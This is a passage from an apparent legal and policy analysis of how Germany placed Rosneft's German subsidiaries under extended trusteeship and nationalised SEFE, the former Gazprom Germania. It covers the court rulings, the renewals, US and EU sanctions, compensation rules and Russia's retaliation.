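How courts read the treaty also matters to German investors. The energy company Wintershall Dea brought a case against Russia under the treaty in 2024, and UNCTAD's *Russian Federation*, a United Nations list of investment disputes, records it as pending. If a tribunal adopted the Leipzig court's narrow definition of expropriation, Russia could use that definition against German companies that have lost control of their Russian businesses but still own the shares.

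When Bulgaria seized control of the Russian oil company Lukoil's assets in November 2025, its law, unlike Germany's, barred any challenge in domestic courts. Lukoil's Geneva-based subsidiary Litasco responded with a notice of dispute under the Swiss-Bulgarian investment treaty and the Energy Charter Treaty, according to Global Sanctions' *Litasco begins process of ICSID arbitration against Bulgaria over Lukoil Bulgaria sanctions* (2026). Bulgaria avoided a trial at home like the one in Leipzig, but it may have to defend the seizure before international arbitrators.

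## When a temporary measure lasts for years

In March 2023 the Bundesverwaltungsgericht accepted the loss of Rosneft's voting rights partly because it would last only six months. By December 2026 Rosneft had been without those votes for more than four years, under two successive statutes, and no court seems to have decided whether the loss was lawful after the first six months. The arrangement could have ended if Rosneft had sold its German companies or Germany had expropriated them, but neither happened.

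### Six renewals

Section 17 allows the ministry to extend a trusteeship any number of times, by up to six months each time, as long as the conditions for ordering one still hold. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht counted the short time limits among the rules that protect owners. Because of these limits, the ministry has to review the facts twice a year and issue a new order that the owner can challenge.

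The ministry extended the trusteeship six times, as Rosneft Deutschland (2022) records in a notice it has updated since:

| Order | Issued | In force until | Total length by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | September 2022 | 15 March 2023 | 6 months |
| First extension | March 2023 | 10 September 2023 | 12 months |
| Second | September 2023 | 10 March 2024 | 18 months |
| Third | March 2024 | 10 September 2024 | 24 months |
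| Fourth | September 2024 | March 2025 | 30 months |
| Fifth | March 2025 | 10 September 2025 | 36 months |
| Sixth | September 2025 | 10 March 2026 | 42 months |

The ministry justified the first extension mainly by what would happen if the trustee left. It expected business partners to withdraw, including suppliers of materials that the Schwedt refinery needs to process oil. It thought the refineries would then be unable to buy crude from enough different sources. The other danger from 2022, a Russian oil cut-off, had largely disappeared once the companies stopped buying Russian crude.

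The reasons for the third extension, in March 2024, were similar. Banks, insurers and other partners would refuse to work with companies run by Rosneft. Many recent contracts reportedly let the other party terminate if Rosneft regained control, according to Kędzierski (2024), in *Another extension of the trusteeship over Rosneft's German assets*. Interfax (2025) reported that the ministry wanted the sixth extension to keep the refineries running and fuel supplies secure.

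This kind of danger doesn't fade with time. The ministry's files from 2022, which the judgment on Omnilex cites, describe the purpose of a trusteeship as *sanktionsrechtliche Entmakelung*, roughly "removing the taint of sanctions". The taint came from the owner, so officials could expect it to return if the owner regained control, whether in 2023 or in 2026. The termination clauses gave them even more reason to expect this, because the trusteeship had brought partners back on terms that let them leave as soon as it ended.

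Renewing the trusteeship therefore became easier to justify over time, even if Rosneft did nothing new to endanger supply. The ministry could argue that the underlying problem remained because Rosneft still owned the companies and the war in Ukraine continued. That argument is fair, but it could justify renewal just as well after ten years. A government that took control of an AI developer because of a dangerous model would probably face the same difficulty, since the model would be no safer six months later.

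### The ruling of December 2023

On 17 April 2023, Rosneft's holding companies sued over the first extension. In its decision of 14 December 2023 in that case (8 A 2.23), the Bundesverwaltungsgericht only ordered the government to disclose redacted passages in two expert reports on the refinery's importance for supply. It did not settle whether the extension was lawful.

The government had argued that there was nothing left to decide because the first extension had expired on 10 September. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht disagreed, finding that the extension was probably still the legal basis for steps the trustee had taken under it. Even if it no longer had any legal effect, the owners had an interest in a ruling because they had put a figure on their alleged losses and wanted compensation. If a lawsuit became pointless whenever a short-term order expired, a government could renew the order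 every six months and rarely have to defend it in court.

The judges treated Section 17's constitutionality as settled, and they saw no sign that the companies had stopped operating critical infrastructure. But they still had to decide whether there was a concrete danger in March 2023, and the ministry could not rely on the court's finding for September 2022. They declined to require the unredacted version of an August 2022 report on a possible Russian oil cut-off because the companies no longer bought Russian crude, which made the report out of date.

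The judges wanted the figures on replacing the Schwedt refinery's output with deliveries by tank wagon. A new expert report could not replace those figures, because only what the ministry had known at the time counted.

The owners therefore got a real but slow review of the renewal. The court decided on the documents nearly eight months after the owners sued, when the second extension was already half over. In early 2024 both sides asked the court to pause the suits over the first two extensions because of talks about a sale, so the judges did not get to use the evidence they had requested to test a renewal. Kędzierski wrote that Rosneft had withdrawn its complaint, but the court's spokeswoman told Nordot that the proceedings would rest until a party asked to continue.

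### How long is too long

The court gave its clearest warning about duration in paragraph 109 of the March 2023 judgment, where it said that the trusteeship can become equivalent in effect to expropriation if it lasts long enough in total. Members of parliament from the Left party quoted this passage in a written question to the government in June 2026 (Görke, Wissler and colleagues (2026), in *Rettung der Raffinerie PCK in Schwedt*).

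The judges did not say where the threshold lies, but they referred to the total duration. The ministry therefore can't defend a seventh period simply by saying that it also lasts only six months.

After more than four years, Rosneft has a good argument that it has lost its essential powers more than temporarily, as the court's test under the German-Soviet investment treaty requires. It has not been able to appoint a manager, set a strategy or decide on a dividend since September 2022, and it has no date for getting these powers back. Rosneft would find it harder to meet the other part of the test, which is to show that it keeps hardly more than the "shell" of ownership. It can still sell the companies, and the German government has pressed it to do so. The trustee has also kept the business going, so there is something to sell. A court might say that an owner who can get several billion euros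 for its shares owns more than a shell, but this argument would be weak if sanctions or a lack of buyers made a sale impossible in practice.

Even if the trusteeship lasted long enough to count as expropriation, Rosneft would not necessarily get its votes back. Most investment treaties let states expropriate foreign investors if they pay compensation, so Germany would more likely owe money. For Rosneft Deutschland, which the German-Soviet treaty does not cover, duration matters mainly for whether the trusteeship is still proportionate. With each renewal, the ministry could rely less on the measure being short, and Rosneft could press harder on why the state had not found a permanent solution.

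### Why Rosneft did not sell

In 2023 Germany tried to get Rosneft to sell its German business, but German negotiators thought the Russian side was only pretending to be interested. In early February 2024 the ministry formally summoned the owners for talks that could have led to expropriation. Bloomberg (2024) reported that German officials also met Rosneft's chief executive, Igor Sechin, including during a visit to Turkey. On 28 February the two sides agreed that Rosneft would sell the business by the end of August.

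The German government announced the start of the sale on 1 March and said that Rosneft wanted to finish by September, when the next trusteeship period would end (Alkousaa and Wacket (2024), in *Russia's Rosneft starts sale of German assets, Berlin says*). The threat of expropriation seems to have produced Rosneft's agreement to sell, and Kędzierski suggested that getting this agreement may have been the threat's main purpose. But once the ministry had accepted a voluntary sale, it had little left to threaten Rosneft with if the company didn't complete the sale.

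Several buyers came up over the next two years:

- Qatar negotiated but could not agree on a price with the Russian side, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Komersant Ukrainian's *US gives Germany six months to resolve Rosneft Deutschland status* (2025). Its investment company already owned a large stake in the Rosneft parent.
- KazMunayGas, Kazakhstan's state oil company, had shown interest and already sold oil to Schwedt. The Russian and Kazakh leaders reportedly discussed a sale in November 2024, but nothing concrete had followed by March 2025, when OSW again thought Russia might be playing for time.
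- Sunoco, an American fuel company, was the subject of speculation in early 2026, after Germany had approved its purchase of the fuel storage company TanQuid.

Setting a price was difficult partly because estimates of the companies' value differed widely. Russian media put it at about $7 billion, but a source told the Reuters reporters O'Donnell and Steitz that it might be less than half of that. A buyer also had to account for a refinery that had lost its usual crude, and any buyer from outside the EU needed German approval.

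Rosneft had its own reasons to wait. Kędzierski noted that it was unclear whether a buyer could send the purchase price to Russia, or whether EU sanctions would freeze it. Rosneft might therefore gain little by selling, and if it kept its shares it could hope for a change in German or American policy. It had already lost its votes and could not take profits out of Germany, so another six months of trusteeship did it relatively little further harm. This made the trusteeship a rather weak way to get Rosneft to sell.

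### Why Germany did not expropriate

Expropriation would have settled who owned the companies, but in early 2024 the Chancellery reportedly feared Russian retaliation, and the finance ministry did not want to pay compensation estimated at up to €7–8 billion. The government was short of money, and a trusteeship costs the federal budget very little because the companies pay for it.

By September 2025 OSW considered it impossible to return the companies to Rosneft's control and politically unfeasible to expropriate them. The remaining option was a voluntary sale, which depended on Rosneft. Both governments therefore had reason to prefer another renewal, since it let Germany avoid a large bill and a confrontation, and let Russia keep a majority stake in a refinery that supplies Berlin.

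Waiting may have been more expensive than it looked. If the trusteeship lasts long enough to amount to expropriation, Germany could owe compensation without having gained ownership. Delay may also hold up investment. Görke and colleagues cited a figure of €15 billion for converting the Schwedt refinery to climate-friendly production by 2035, and asked the government how it intended to secure the money. A trustee whose mandate ends in six months can't easily commit to such a project, and private partners may not want to commit without knowing who will own the refinery.

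### American sanctions set a deadline

Pressure to settle the matter came from the United States, which imposed sanctions on Russia's largest oil companies, including Rosneft, on 22 October 2025. The sanctions also worried banks and suppliers outside the United States, because the US government can punish foreign companies that deal with a sanctioned group.

Within days, the German economy ministry said US authorities had assured it that they did not intend to target the German subsidiaries. It still expected "further clarifications that provide legal certainty", according to The Moscow Times' *Germany Says Rosneft Subsidiaries Not Affected by U.S. Sanctions* (2025). On 29 October, the United States issued a licence permitting dealings with the subsidiaries until 29 April 2026. The day before, Bloomberg's sources had said Washington was considering a non-renewable licence that would give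 Germany six months to resolve the companies' ownership. Britain had also sanctioned Rosneft, but its licence lasts until 22 October 2027.

The American deadline affected the refineries well before it arrived. In the weeks before March 2026, some contractors reportedly refused to sign agreements that went beyond April. Refineries order crude several weeks ahead, so a licence ending in late April was already a problem earlier in the spring. Schwedt was thought to be the refinery most at risk, possibly of insolvency (OSW's *The indefinite derogation of Rosneft's German assets from US sanctions*).

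Germany responded by strengthening the trusteeship rather than ending it. The Ost-Ausschuss (2026), an association of German companies that do business in eastern Europe, had heard that a clearer statutory basis was an important American condition. According to OSW, the US government had assured the German government that an open-ended trusteeship would be enough for an open-ended exemption. Parliament then passed the legislation within a month.

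The ministry issued the new order on 27 February 2026, and the American exemption followed on 5 March. The exemption covers the two German companies and any business in which they together hold at least 50% (Interfax, *OFAC issues open-ended license for transactions with Rosneft's German subsidiaries*, 2026). That includes the Schwedt refinery but not the Karlsruhe and Bavarian refineries, where they hold less than 50%.

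The American deadline could have forced Germany to choose between a sale and expropriation. Instead, it helped produce a trusteeship without an end date, and the exemption removed the deadline.

### From section 17 to section 6a

The power to order a trusteeship under Section 6a of the Foreign Trade Act depends on EU sanctions. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the ministry may use it if Article 5aa(1)(c) of the EU's main sanctions regulation prohibits transactions with a company and the prohibition creates, for example, a "potential risk" that essential demand in Germany or part of it will not be met. Article 5aa(1)(c) covers companies that act on behalf of certain Russian state-controlled groups, or at their direction.

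The EU's 18th sanctions package, adopted in July 2025, made an exception for companies under trusteeship. osna.fm's *Germany Places Rosneft Subsidiaries Under Trust Administration to Safeguard Energy Supply* connects section 6a with this package. EU law prohibits business with a German company that takes instructions from Rosneft, but allows it if a trustee gives the instructions. Section 6a lets the German ministry appoint a trustee because of that prohibition.

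| | Section 17, Energy Security Act | Section 6a, Foreign Trade Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A concrete danger that the company will fail in its tasks, with a threat to security of supply | An EU ban on transactions with the company that puts essential demand at risk, for example |
| Duration | Up to six months, renewable by up to six months at a time | No end date; the order lasts as long as its conditions hold |
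| What happens if the ministry does nothing | The trusteeship ends | The trusteeship continues |
| Court for Rosneft's lawsuit | Bundesverwaltungsgericht, as first and last instance | Higher Administrative Court of Berlin-Brandenburg |

The new trigger is much easier for the ministry to prove. In 2022 the ministry had to predict how banks and insurers would behave, even though the law allowed them to deal with Rosneft's companies. Under section 6a it can point to a legal ban. It still has to show that the ban would endanger supply, but "potential risk" sounds weaker than a concrete danger. Some of that difference may come from the English translation.

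Rosneft could object that the danger now comes from governments, including Germany's, which agreed to the sanctions. The ministry can reasonably reply that a German company can't do business if EU law forbids everyone to deal with it, so without a trustee Rosneft's shares could quickly lose most of their value. On this view, the trusteeship preserves what Rosneft owns, and Rosneft couldn't run its companies under the sanctions anyway.

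The change in duration is more troubling for an owner. Under section 17, the ministry had to make its case again every six months, and a government that had lost interest could let the order expire. Now Rosneft has to show that the conditions no longer hold, and go to court if the ministry disagrees. The owner has lost one of the protections the Bundesverwaltungsgericht named when it reviewed the first order.

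A court could make up for some of this. German courts often judge a continuing order by the facts at the time of the hearing rather than those when the authority issued it. If they did so here, Rosneft could rely on any improvement since February 2026. The Higher Administrative Court's ruling may also not be final, because parties can normally ask for an appeal to the Bundesverwaltungsgericht on points of law. An appeal would allow a correction that was impossible in 2023, but it could delay a final judgment.

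The order is also less permanent than it looks. The EU has usually extended its economic sanctions on Russia for six months at a time, and every member state has to agree. If one government blocked an extension and the relevant ban expired, the trusteeship would lose its legal basis. In effect, the six-monthly renewal decision has moved from the German ministry to the EU, and it no longer depends on whether Schwedt is still important for Germany's fuel supply.

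The new legal basis probably does not reset the time counted toward the expropriation threshold, because the same agency has held the same votes since September 2022 and the court's warning concerned the effect on the owner. The ministry might argue that the 2026 order responds to a different danger and so needs a separate assessment. That could justify the new order, but Rosneft would still have been without its votes for the previous three and a half years.

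### The lawsuit of 2026

Rosneft's suit against the new order reached the Higher Administrative Court on 30 March 2026, at about the end of the month that German law generally allows for challenging an administrative order. According to osna.fm, the company filed it as a procedural safeguard, without setting out its full legal arguments. The filing preserved Rosneft's right to challenge the order without committing it to a trial.

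Michael Kellner, a Green member of parliament who had helped lead the economy ministry under the previous government, thought the new trusteeship carried a high legal risk and that expropriation would have been safer. Expropriation would at least have settled who controlled the refinery, but Germany would have had to pay compensation, and Rosneft could still have sued over the amount.

By May the government and Rosneft were discussing a pause in the suit but had not agreed on one (osna.fm's *Germany Negotiates Potential Pause with Rosneft Over Dispute Blocking German Refinery Operations*). In October the government disclosed, in answer to a parliamentary question, that the suit was on hold (*Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt*, 2026). Neither side appears to have publicly explained why.

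New talks about a sale may be one reason for the pause, since such talks led to the one in 2024. Both sides also had something to lose from a judgment. A defeat for Germany could have unsettled business partners and cast doubt on the American exemption, while a defeat for Rosneft would have weakened its claim that the trusteeship had become an expropriation. A pause lets Rosneft keep that claim and leaves the voting rights with the Federal Network Agency. Unlike in 2024, though, no approaching expiry date forces either side to act.

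The main uncertainty now is how long the sanctions will last. In October 2026, after the American and Russian presidents agreed a deal on diesel, the German government said that its position had not changed and that it did not depend on Russian supplies (n-tv's *Bundesregierung nimmt Trumps Diesel-Deal "zur Kenntnis"* (2026)). If the EU lifted the relevant ban, the ministry could try to return to section 17. But it would have to show that banks and insurers would still avoid Rosneft's companies after the sanctions ended, which would be harder to prove than in 2022.

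## From control to ownership: the nationalisation of SEFE

Rosneft's German companies could stay under trusteeship for years partly because they had money, whereas SEFE, the former Gazprom Germania, was running out of it. On 14 November 2022, a little over seven months after taking over SEFE's voting rights, the German government took ownership of the company. The ministry reduced the old share capital to zero and issued new shares only to a federal holding company.

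### Why control was not enough

SEFE had sold gas to utilities and factories in advance and relied on long-term contracts with Gazprom to supply it. On 11 May 2022 Russia imposed sanctions on the company and its subsidiaries, which cut them off from that gas. They then had to buy replacement gas on the exchange at many times the old price, according to OSW's *Germany: nationalisation of Gazprom's gas assets* (2022).

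A trustee can replace managers and stop payments, but it can't make gas cheaper. If SEFE had promised a utility gas at €30 per megawatt-hour and had to buy it for €130, it would lose €100 on each megawatt-hour. A loan of €1 billion would cover the losses on ten terawatt-hours. After delivering the gas, SEFE would still owe the €1 billion and would have no asset to set against the debt.

The actual loans were much larger. KfW, the state-owned development bank, provided up to €9.8 billion in June 2022, according to Global Trade Alert. The limit later rose to €11.8 billion, and on 14 November to €13.8 billion. BMWK attributed the last increase to the loss of the gas levy, a planned surcharge on gas customers to help importers pay for replacement gas. The government had dropped the levy shortly before it was due to start.

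The loans let SEFE pay its bills but did not increase its equity, the amount by which a company's assets exceed its debts. Gazprom Germania had equity of €2.2 billion in 2020. By November 2022 its losses exceeded its equity by more than €2 billion. SEFE said only that its equity was almost completely used up, but the ministry based its order on over-indebtedness. A restructuring adviser hired by the Federal Network Agency recommended a change of ownership and estimated that the company needed €7.7 billion in capital.

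In theory, the state could have put in the capital without taking the shares, but this would have raised the value of shares that belonged to Gazprom or to the unknown people behind Palmary. Whoever owned them would have got back a company recapitalised with public money when the trusteeship ended. More loans would have avoided this, since a company has to repay its lenders before its shareholders get anything, but SEFE would have remained over-indebted.

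Banks and other business partners were also ending their relations with SEFE, or refusing to start any, because they did not know who owned it. A trusteeship could reassure partners that the owner had no say, as it later did at Rosneft's companies. But SEFE also had more debts than assets, so its partners had to worry about whether it would pay them.

The ministry had prepared for nationalisation well before November, having the future holding company set up in May. Only weeks earlier, the Federal Network Agency had assured the public that no nationalisation had taken place. OSW thought the government held back because it feared Russia would retaliate by cutting off all gas to Germany. This reason largely disappeared when Gazprom stopped its deliveries at the end of August.

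### The capital measure, step by step

Section 17a of the Energy Security Act lets the ministry change the capital of a company already under trusteeship, but only if there is a concrete danger that the business cannot otherwise continue in line with its importance for the energy supply. SEFE's trusteeship ran until 15 December, so the ministry had to act before then or renew the trusteeship.

The ministry ordered the first three of the following steps on 14 November, and the fourth came in December:

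1. SEFE's reserves went towards covering its losses. The statute text at TH Wildau allows a capital reduction only after the company has used up all reserves above 10% of the remaining share capital. Since 10% of zero is zero, nothing could stay in reserve.
2. The share capital of €225.6 million fell to zero. The former owner thereby lost its position as shareholder.
3. SEFE received new share capital of €225.595 million, practically the same amount as before. Only Securing Energy for Europe Holding GmbH, which belongs entirely to the federal government, could subscribe to it.
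4. The government turned €6.3 billion of the KfW loan into equity. As SEFE (2022) described the plan, the government would acquire KfW's claims against the company and contribute them to its capital reserve, which would cancel that part of the debt.

The table shows how the money moved at each of these steps. It assumes SEFE's debts exceeded its assets by exactly €2 billion at the start, the lowest figure compatible with OSW's account, and ignores profits and losses in the weeks between steps.

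| | Share capital | Total equity | Limit of the KfW loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | €0.23 billion | −€2.0 billion | €11.8 billion |
| After the old capital is written off | €0 | −€2.0 billion | €11.8 billion |
| After the federal holding company pays in | €0.23 billion | −€1.8 billion | €13.8 billion |
| After the conversion in December | €0.23 billion | €4.5 billion | €7.5 billion |

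Writing off the old capital removed the former owner from the company and made it bear the losses, up to the amount of its capital, but brought in no money. Even after issuing new shares, SEFE owed about €1.8 billion more than it owned, so the change of owner alone did not rescue it. German insolvency law lets an over-indebted company keep operating if it will probably survive, and SEFE could presumably show this because it had the government's backing.

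Companies in trouble often cut their capital to zero and raise new capital at the same time, but normally their shareholders vote on this and can buy some of the new shares. The Federal Network Agency held all the votes in SEFE but did not pass the resolution itself, probably because section 17 forbids a trustee to transfer the shares. Voting the owner out of the company would have been hard to distinguish from a transfer.

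Section 17a also changes the rules on hearings. The ministry must give the owner a chance to carry out the capital measure by agreement, but it may skip the hearing if holding one would take disproportionate effort or endanger the purpose of the measure. This is a looser test than the "imminent danger" the ministry had to show in Rosneft's case. With SEFE, the ministry could also have argued that it did not know whom to ask, since the ownership was still unclear in November.

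The ministry may reduce a company's capital only to offset a fall in value or cover other losses. SEFE met this condition, but a healthy company would not, so the ministry could not wipe out its shareholders this way. It could still shrink their stake by ordering a capital increase that excludes them, but only if the business could not otherwise continue. A profitable AI developer would not meet that condition, even if its models were dangerous.

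### What the former owner could claim

Section 17a of the Act requires compensation for a capital measure and sets the rules for it. (Section 17b, added later, covers transfers of individual assets.) The federal government must pay the company's market value in money, based on a formal valuation. The payment is due on the day the measure takes effect and earns interest from that day at one percentage point above the statutory base rate.

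The Act provides an *Ausgleich*, roughly an adjustment payment, when a trusteeship burdens an owner too heavily. It uses a different word for the payment due after a capital measure, *Entschädigung*, which is the constitution's term for compensation for expropriation. This wording suggests that parliament expected it might have to pay for a capital measure as it would for an expropriation, whether or not a court would call it one.

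SEFE may have been worth nothing in November 2022. OSW thought that compensation could be zero or purely symbolic, because the company's debts exceeded its assets. That is a reasonable guess, but a company with negative book equity can still have market value. SEFE owned large gas storage sites and stakes in pipelines, and gas prices could fall, so a buyer might have paid something for the chance that the company would recover.

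The ministry could reasonably answer that no buyer could have waited for a recovery without billions in state loans, and that an owner can hardly claim the value of help that only the state was willing to give. Gazprom had also contributed to the losses by stopping its own deliveries, though it could cite the Russian government's sanctions as the reason.

The former owner might have no claim to compensation under the Act even if SEFE was worth something. As with a trusteeship, companies based outside the EU generally cannot claim, because they lack the constitutional right to property. BMWK did not mention this restriction when it announced in November 2022 that the capital reduction went "hand in hand with compensation". But the Act does not affect Germany's treaty obligations, so the German-Soviet investment treaty of 1989 may have been the former owner's best route to a payment.

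The ministry had papers on how the trusteeship related to that treaty and to the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments. Someone requested them in October 2022, and the ministry refused in a letter of 10 May 2023, BMWK's *Bescheid nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2023). It explained that it was also using the papers to prepare the decision on compensation, and that they contained company data and expert reports from which a reader could estimate the amount. The ministry had not yet set the amount, six months after the payment fell due, and does not appear to have published one since.

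### The expropriation procedure Germany did not use

Sections 18 to 23 of the Act contain a separate procedure for expropriating an energy company's shares. The state may use it only if expropriation is necessary to maintain the energy supply and a temporary trusteeship would not be enough. The ministry issues a decree with the finance ministry's agreement, and the existing shares pass to KfW or a federally owned company. Shareholders receive the market value as compensation, as they do with a capital measure.

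The owner has two weeks after the decree's publication to challenge it in the Federal Administrative Court. If the court declares the decree invalid, the state still keeps the shares at first. The former owner then has a month to demand them back and must return the compensation in exchange.

The government must also reprivatise an expropriated company as soon as security of supply and the federal budget rules allow. Nobody can sue to force a sale, but the ministry must report its progress to the Bundestag every two years. The Act extends the duty to reprivatise to certain asset transfers under section 17b but not to capital measures, so Germany's duty to sell SEFE came from the EU.

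Expropriation would have suited SEFE poorly because the government would have received the old shares of an over-indebted company and still have needed to find billions in new capital. The capital measure dealt with both the owner and the new shares in a single order. Expropriation would have been a more natural choice for a company with plenty of cash and a difficult owner, such as Rosneft Deutschland, but the government would have had to pay a large sum for it.

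### Uniper, whose owner agreed

Germany nationalised Uniper, another big gas importer, at about the same time and for much the same reason. Uniper had bought more than half of its imported gas from Russia and, like SEFE, had to replace it at market prices. But Uniper's main owner, the Finnish energy group Fortum, was known and willing to negotiate.

Uniper itself applied for help under section 29 of the Act, which makes it easier for the state to stabilise energy companies. BMWK (2022) announced in September that Uniper would repay a loan from Fortum and release Fortum from a guarantee, since Fortum could terminate both if the ownership changed. Federal funds were to cover the resulting gap. Uniper's shareholders approved the changes on 19 December, and the state ended up owning nearly 99% of the company.

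SEFE had also applied for stabilisation, but its application is little evidence of what the owner wanted, because the managers who applied took their instructions from the Federal Network Agency, which controlled the company on the state's behalf.

The Uniper rescue was expensive even though the owner consented. The European Commission approved up to €34.5 billion, of which €8 billion was for shares and the rest was to cover expected losses. Fortum lost Uniper but recovered the money it had lent. When an owner consents, the government also avoids a dispute about compensation, and this may be a considerable benefit when the owner is a company from a friendly state.

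| | Capital measure (SEFE) | Expropriation (not used) | Agreed takeover (Uniper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in the Act | Section 17a | Sections 18 to 23 | Section 29 |
| How the state becomes owner | It cancels the old shares and buys all the new ones | It takes over the old shares | It acquires nearly 99% by agreement |
| Legal form | Administrative order | Decree | Agreement and shareholders' vote |
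| What the owner gets | Market value, if it has a claim | Market value, if it has a claim | Negotiated terms |
| Source of the duty to sell | EU state-aid conditions | The Act | EU state-aid conditions |

### Lawsuits over SEFE

The Bundesnetzagentur reported that nobody sued over the November order for the capital measure before the deadline, which made the change of owner final. Its history of the case mentions no suit against the trusteeship orders of April and June 2022 either. That does not prove there was none, but the government's lawyers described Rosneft's case, decided in March 2023, as the first dispute over the new instrument.

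There is also no public sign of an investment-treaty claim over the nationalisation. Gazprom has not explained why it did not sue, but a lawsuit would have been awkward. Gazprom had declared in April 2022 that it had left the company, and someone would have had to explain who the owner was, which probably differed under German and Russian law. SEFE's debts also exceeded its assets, so there may have been little money to win.

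Gazprom Export, SEFE's former parent company, has instead sued SEFE's trading arm, SEFE Marketing & Trading, in a St Petersburg commercial court, Interfax reported on 1 April 2026. The court filings did not disclose what Gazprom Export was claiming, according to bne IntelliNews' *Gazprom Export sues former German trading subsidiary SEFE in Russian court* (2026). The claim may concern old gas contracts and be unrelated to the nationalisation. A Russian judgment would be hard to enforce in Germany, though it could threaten assets in countries that recognise it.

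### The EU's conditions

State money can give a company an unfair advantage over its competitors, so the European Commission has to approve such aid. It approved the new share capital in November 2022 and the €6.3 billion on 20 December. It based the second decision on a treaty provision for serious disturbances of the economy, as reported in Agence Europe's *€6.3 billion German support to recapitalise SEFE GmbH gets green light* (2022).

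The approval came with conditions, which OSW's *The EC conditionally approves state aid to Uniper and SEFE* (2023) sets out:

- Germany has to reduce its stake in SEFE to at most 25% plus one share by the end of 2028.
- SEFE has to sell its businesses in Switzerland, Mexico and five countries of central and eastern Europe, and a chain of filling stations.
- Until the end of 2026, or until the state has sold down its stake, SEFE may not buy into other companies unless its operations depend on it, and may not pay its executives bonuses.
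- Germany had to present a long-term strategy for the company in 2023, and a restructuring plan if the strategy did not show that SEFE was viable.

The Commission's conditions did not affect SEFE's gas storage sites or other critical infrastructure in Germany, and the company expected no significant effect on its core business. Uniper had to give up more, including its heat business in Germany and a modern coal plant. In March 2024 the Commission approved changes to Germany's commitments on SEFE, according to IEU Monitoring (2024).

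Under German company law, a stake of 25% plus one share is enough to block changes to the articles of association, so the government can keep a veto over fundamental decisions, but not control of the company. EU law lets member states decide whether companies are publicly or privately owned, but the duty to sell was a condition of the aid. A government that wanted to hold a company permanently, for example because it thought private owners could not run it safely, would have to acquire and fund it on terms a private investor would accept, or persuade the Commission to agree to different conditions.

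### SEFE's finances and the planned sale

SEFE has begun to repay some of the public money. By July 2024 the government had received €275 million under a "claw-back" mechanism that the EU had required, according to Bloomberg's *Germany Earned €275 Million From Shareholding in Former Unit of Gazprom* (2024).

State ownership did not end SEFE's business with Russia, because a capital measure replaces the shareholder but leaves the company's contracts in place. Members of the Bundestag cited media reports from April 2025 that SEFE had imported about 5 billion cubic metres of Russian liquefied gas rather than the agreed 3.7 billion, which earned the Russian state some €300 million more.

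In April 2026 SEFE's chief executive told the Financial Times that Germany was preparing a first step towards privatising the company, according to UNITED24 Media's *Germany Launches $2.4B Privatization of Seized Gazprom Asset to Boost Energy Independence*. By early October the government had approved the sale and was looking for legal advisers, according to the German financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung, as relayed in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета's *Börsen-Zeitung узнала о планах властей Германии продать бывшую "дочку" "Газпрома"* (2026). The same report put SEFE's value at about €6 billion and said the government could sell it directly to an investor or float it on the stock exchange. The sale of Uniper is further along. The government invited bids for it in August, according to Dow Jones' *Bund fordert Kaufinteressenten zu Geboten für Uniper auf* (2026).

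The Left party wants to stop the sales of both Uniper and SEFE, and the Bundestag scheduled a first debate on its motion for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Antrag fordert Stopp der Reprivatisierung von Uniper SE und SEFE GmbH*). Lorenz Gösta Beutin, one of the party's members of parliament, argued in *Stoppt den Ausverkauf von Uniper und SEFE* (Die Linke im Bundestag) that the agreement with the Commission did not require Germany to privatise gas storage and networks. If he is right, the government could keep the parts of SEFE that matter most in a shortage and sell the trading business, though the sale would probably raise less money.

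If SEFE is valued at €6 billion, selling just under 75% of it would bring in about €4.5 billion. The remaining stake and the €275 million would bring the total to just under €6.3 billion, compared with the roughly €6.5 billion the government put into the company's equity. The government would nearly break even, leaving aside interest, later payments and the loans.

n-tv's *Privatisierung von ehemaliger Gazprom-Tochter könnte Milliarden bringen* (2026) raised the question of who is entitled to the proceeds. Under the Act they should go to the federal holding company, because it owns the shares. The former owner could claim at most what SEFE was worth in November 2022. The estimate of €6 billion gives that claim little support, since it is less than the state has put in, but a tribunal applying the investment treaty would not be bound by the German valuation.

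## Retaliation, side effects and whether supply was protected

Germany took control of Gazprom Germania to prevent a chain of defaults in the gas market, and of Rosneft's German companies to keep fuel flowing from the Schwedt refinery. No such chain followed, and north-eastern Germany did not run out of fuel. The takeovers may have prevented the defaults and a fuel shortage, but officials may also have overestimated the danger. They acted before any shortage had begun, and Habeck said on 4 April 2022 that supply was secure at the time (BMWK, 2022). The lack of a shortage afterwards therefore does little by itself to show that the takeovers protected supply.

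### Russia's sanctions on the Gazprom Germania group

On 11 May 2022, five weeks after the first order, Russia imposed sanctions on 31 companies from the EU, the United States and Singapore. The decree banned transactions with them and barred ships linked to them from Russian ports, Kyiv Post reported. Daniel Buda, a member of the European Parliament, noted in a question to the European Commission, *Russian sanctions on Western energy companies* (2022), that most of the sanctioned companies belonged to the Gazprom Germania group, which the German state controlled. The targets included the trader Wingas and Germany's biggest gas storage site, at Rehden in Lower Saxony, according to Cyprus Mail (2022).

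Kyiv Post described the decree as retaliation for Western penalties over the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia does not seem to have officially tied it to the trusteeship. The choice of targets suggests a closer connection, because Russia sanctioned two businesses in which Gazprom had just lost its say. *Shots Fired*, by the energy analyst Vakulenko (2022), notes that the list also included EuRoPol Gaz, the owner of a pipeline through Poland. Poland had suspended Gazprom's shareholder rights in that company on 26 April.

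Gazprom also had a commercial motive. In April it was already refusing to deliver under some of its contracts with the group, even for payment in roubles. Vakulenko thought that these contracts probably gave the German subsidiaries good prices and that the sanctions gave Gazprom a stronger argument for not honouring them.

Habeck said Germany was losing 10 million cubic metres of gas a day, and that the loss affected trading and storage companies but not network operators (Interfax, 2022). Table.Media's *Gazprom* (2022) put the loss at 3% of Russian supplies for the rest of the year. At 10 million cubic metres a day, Germany would have lost about 2.3 billion by the end of December, a little over half of what the Rehden site can hold. The German side even thought the sanctions would make it easier to refill storage, presumably because Gazprom could no longer keep capacity it had booked and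 left empty.

The cost of replacing the gas mattered more than the volume lost. Ten million cubic metres of gas contain roughly 100,000 megawatt-hours of energy, so if replacement gas cost €100 more per megawatt-hour than the old contracts, the group would lose €10 million a day. Losses of this kind led to the state loans of up to €13.8 billion and then to nationalisation. Dutch gas prices, the European benchmark, rose by up to 20% on 12 May, according to Hart Energy. The sanctions cannot account for the whole increase, because Ukraine had halted gas on one transit route just before they were imposed.

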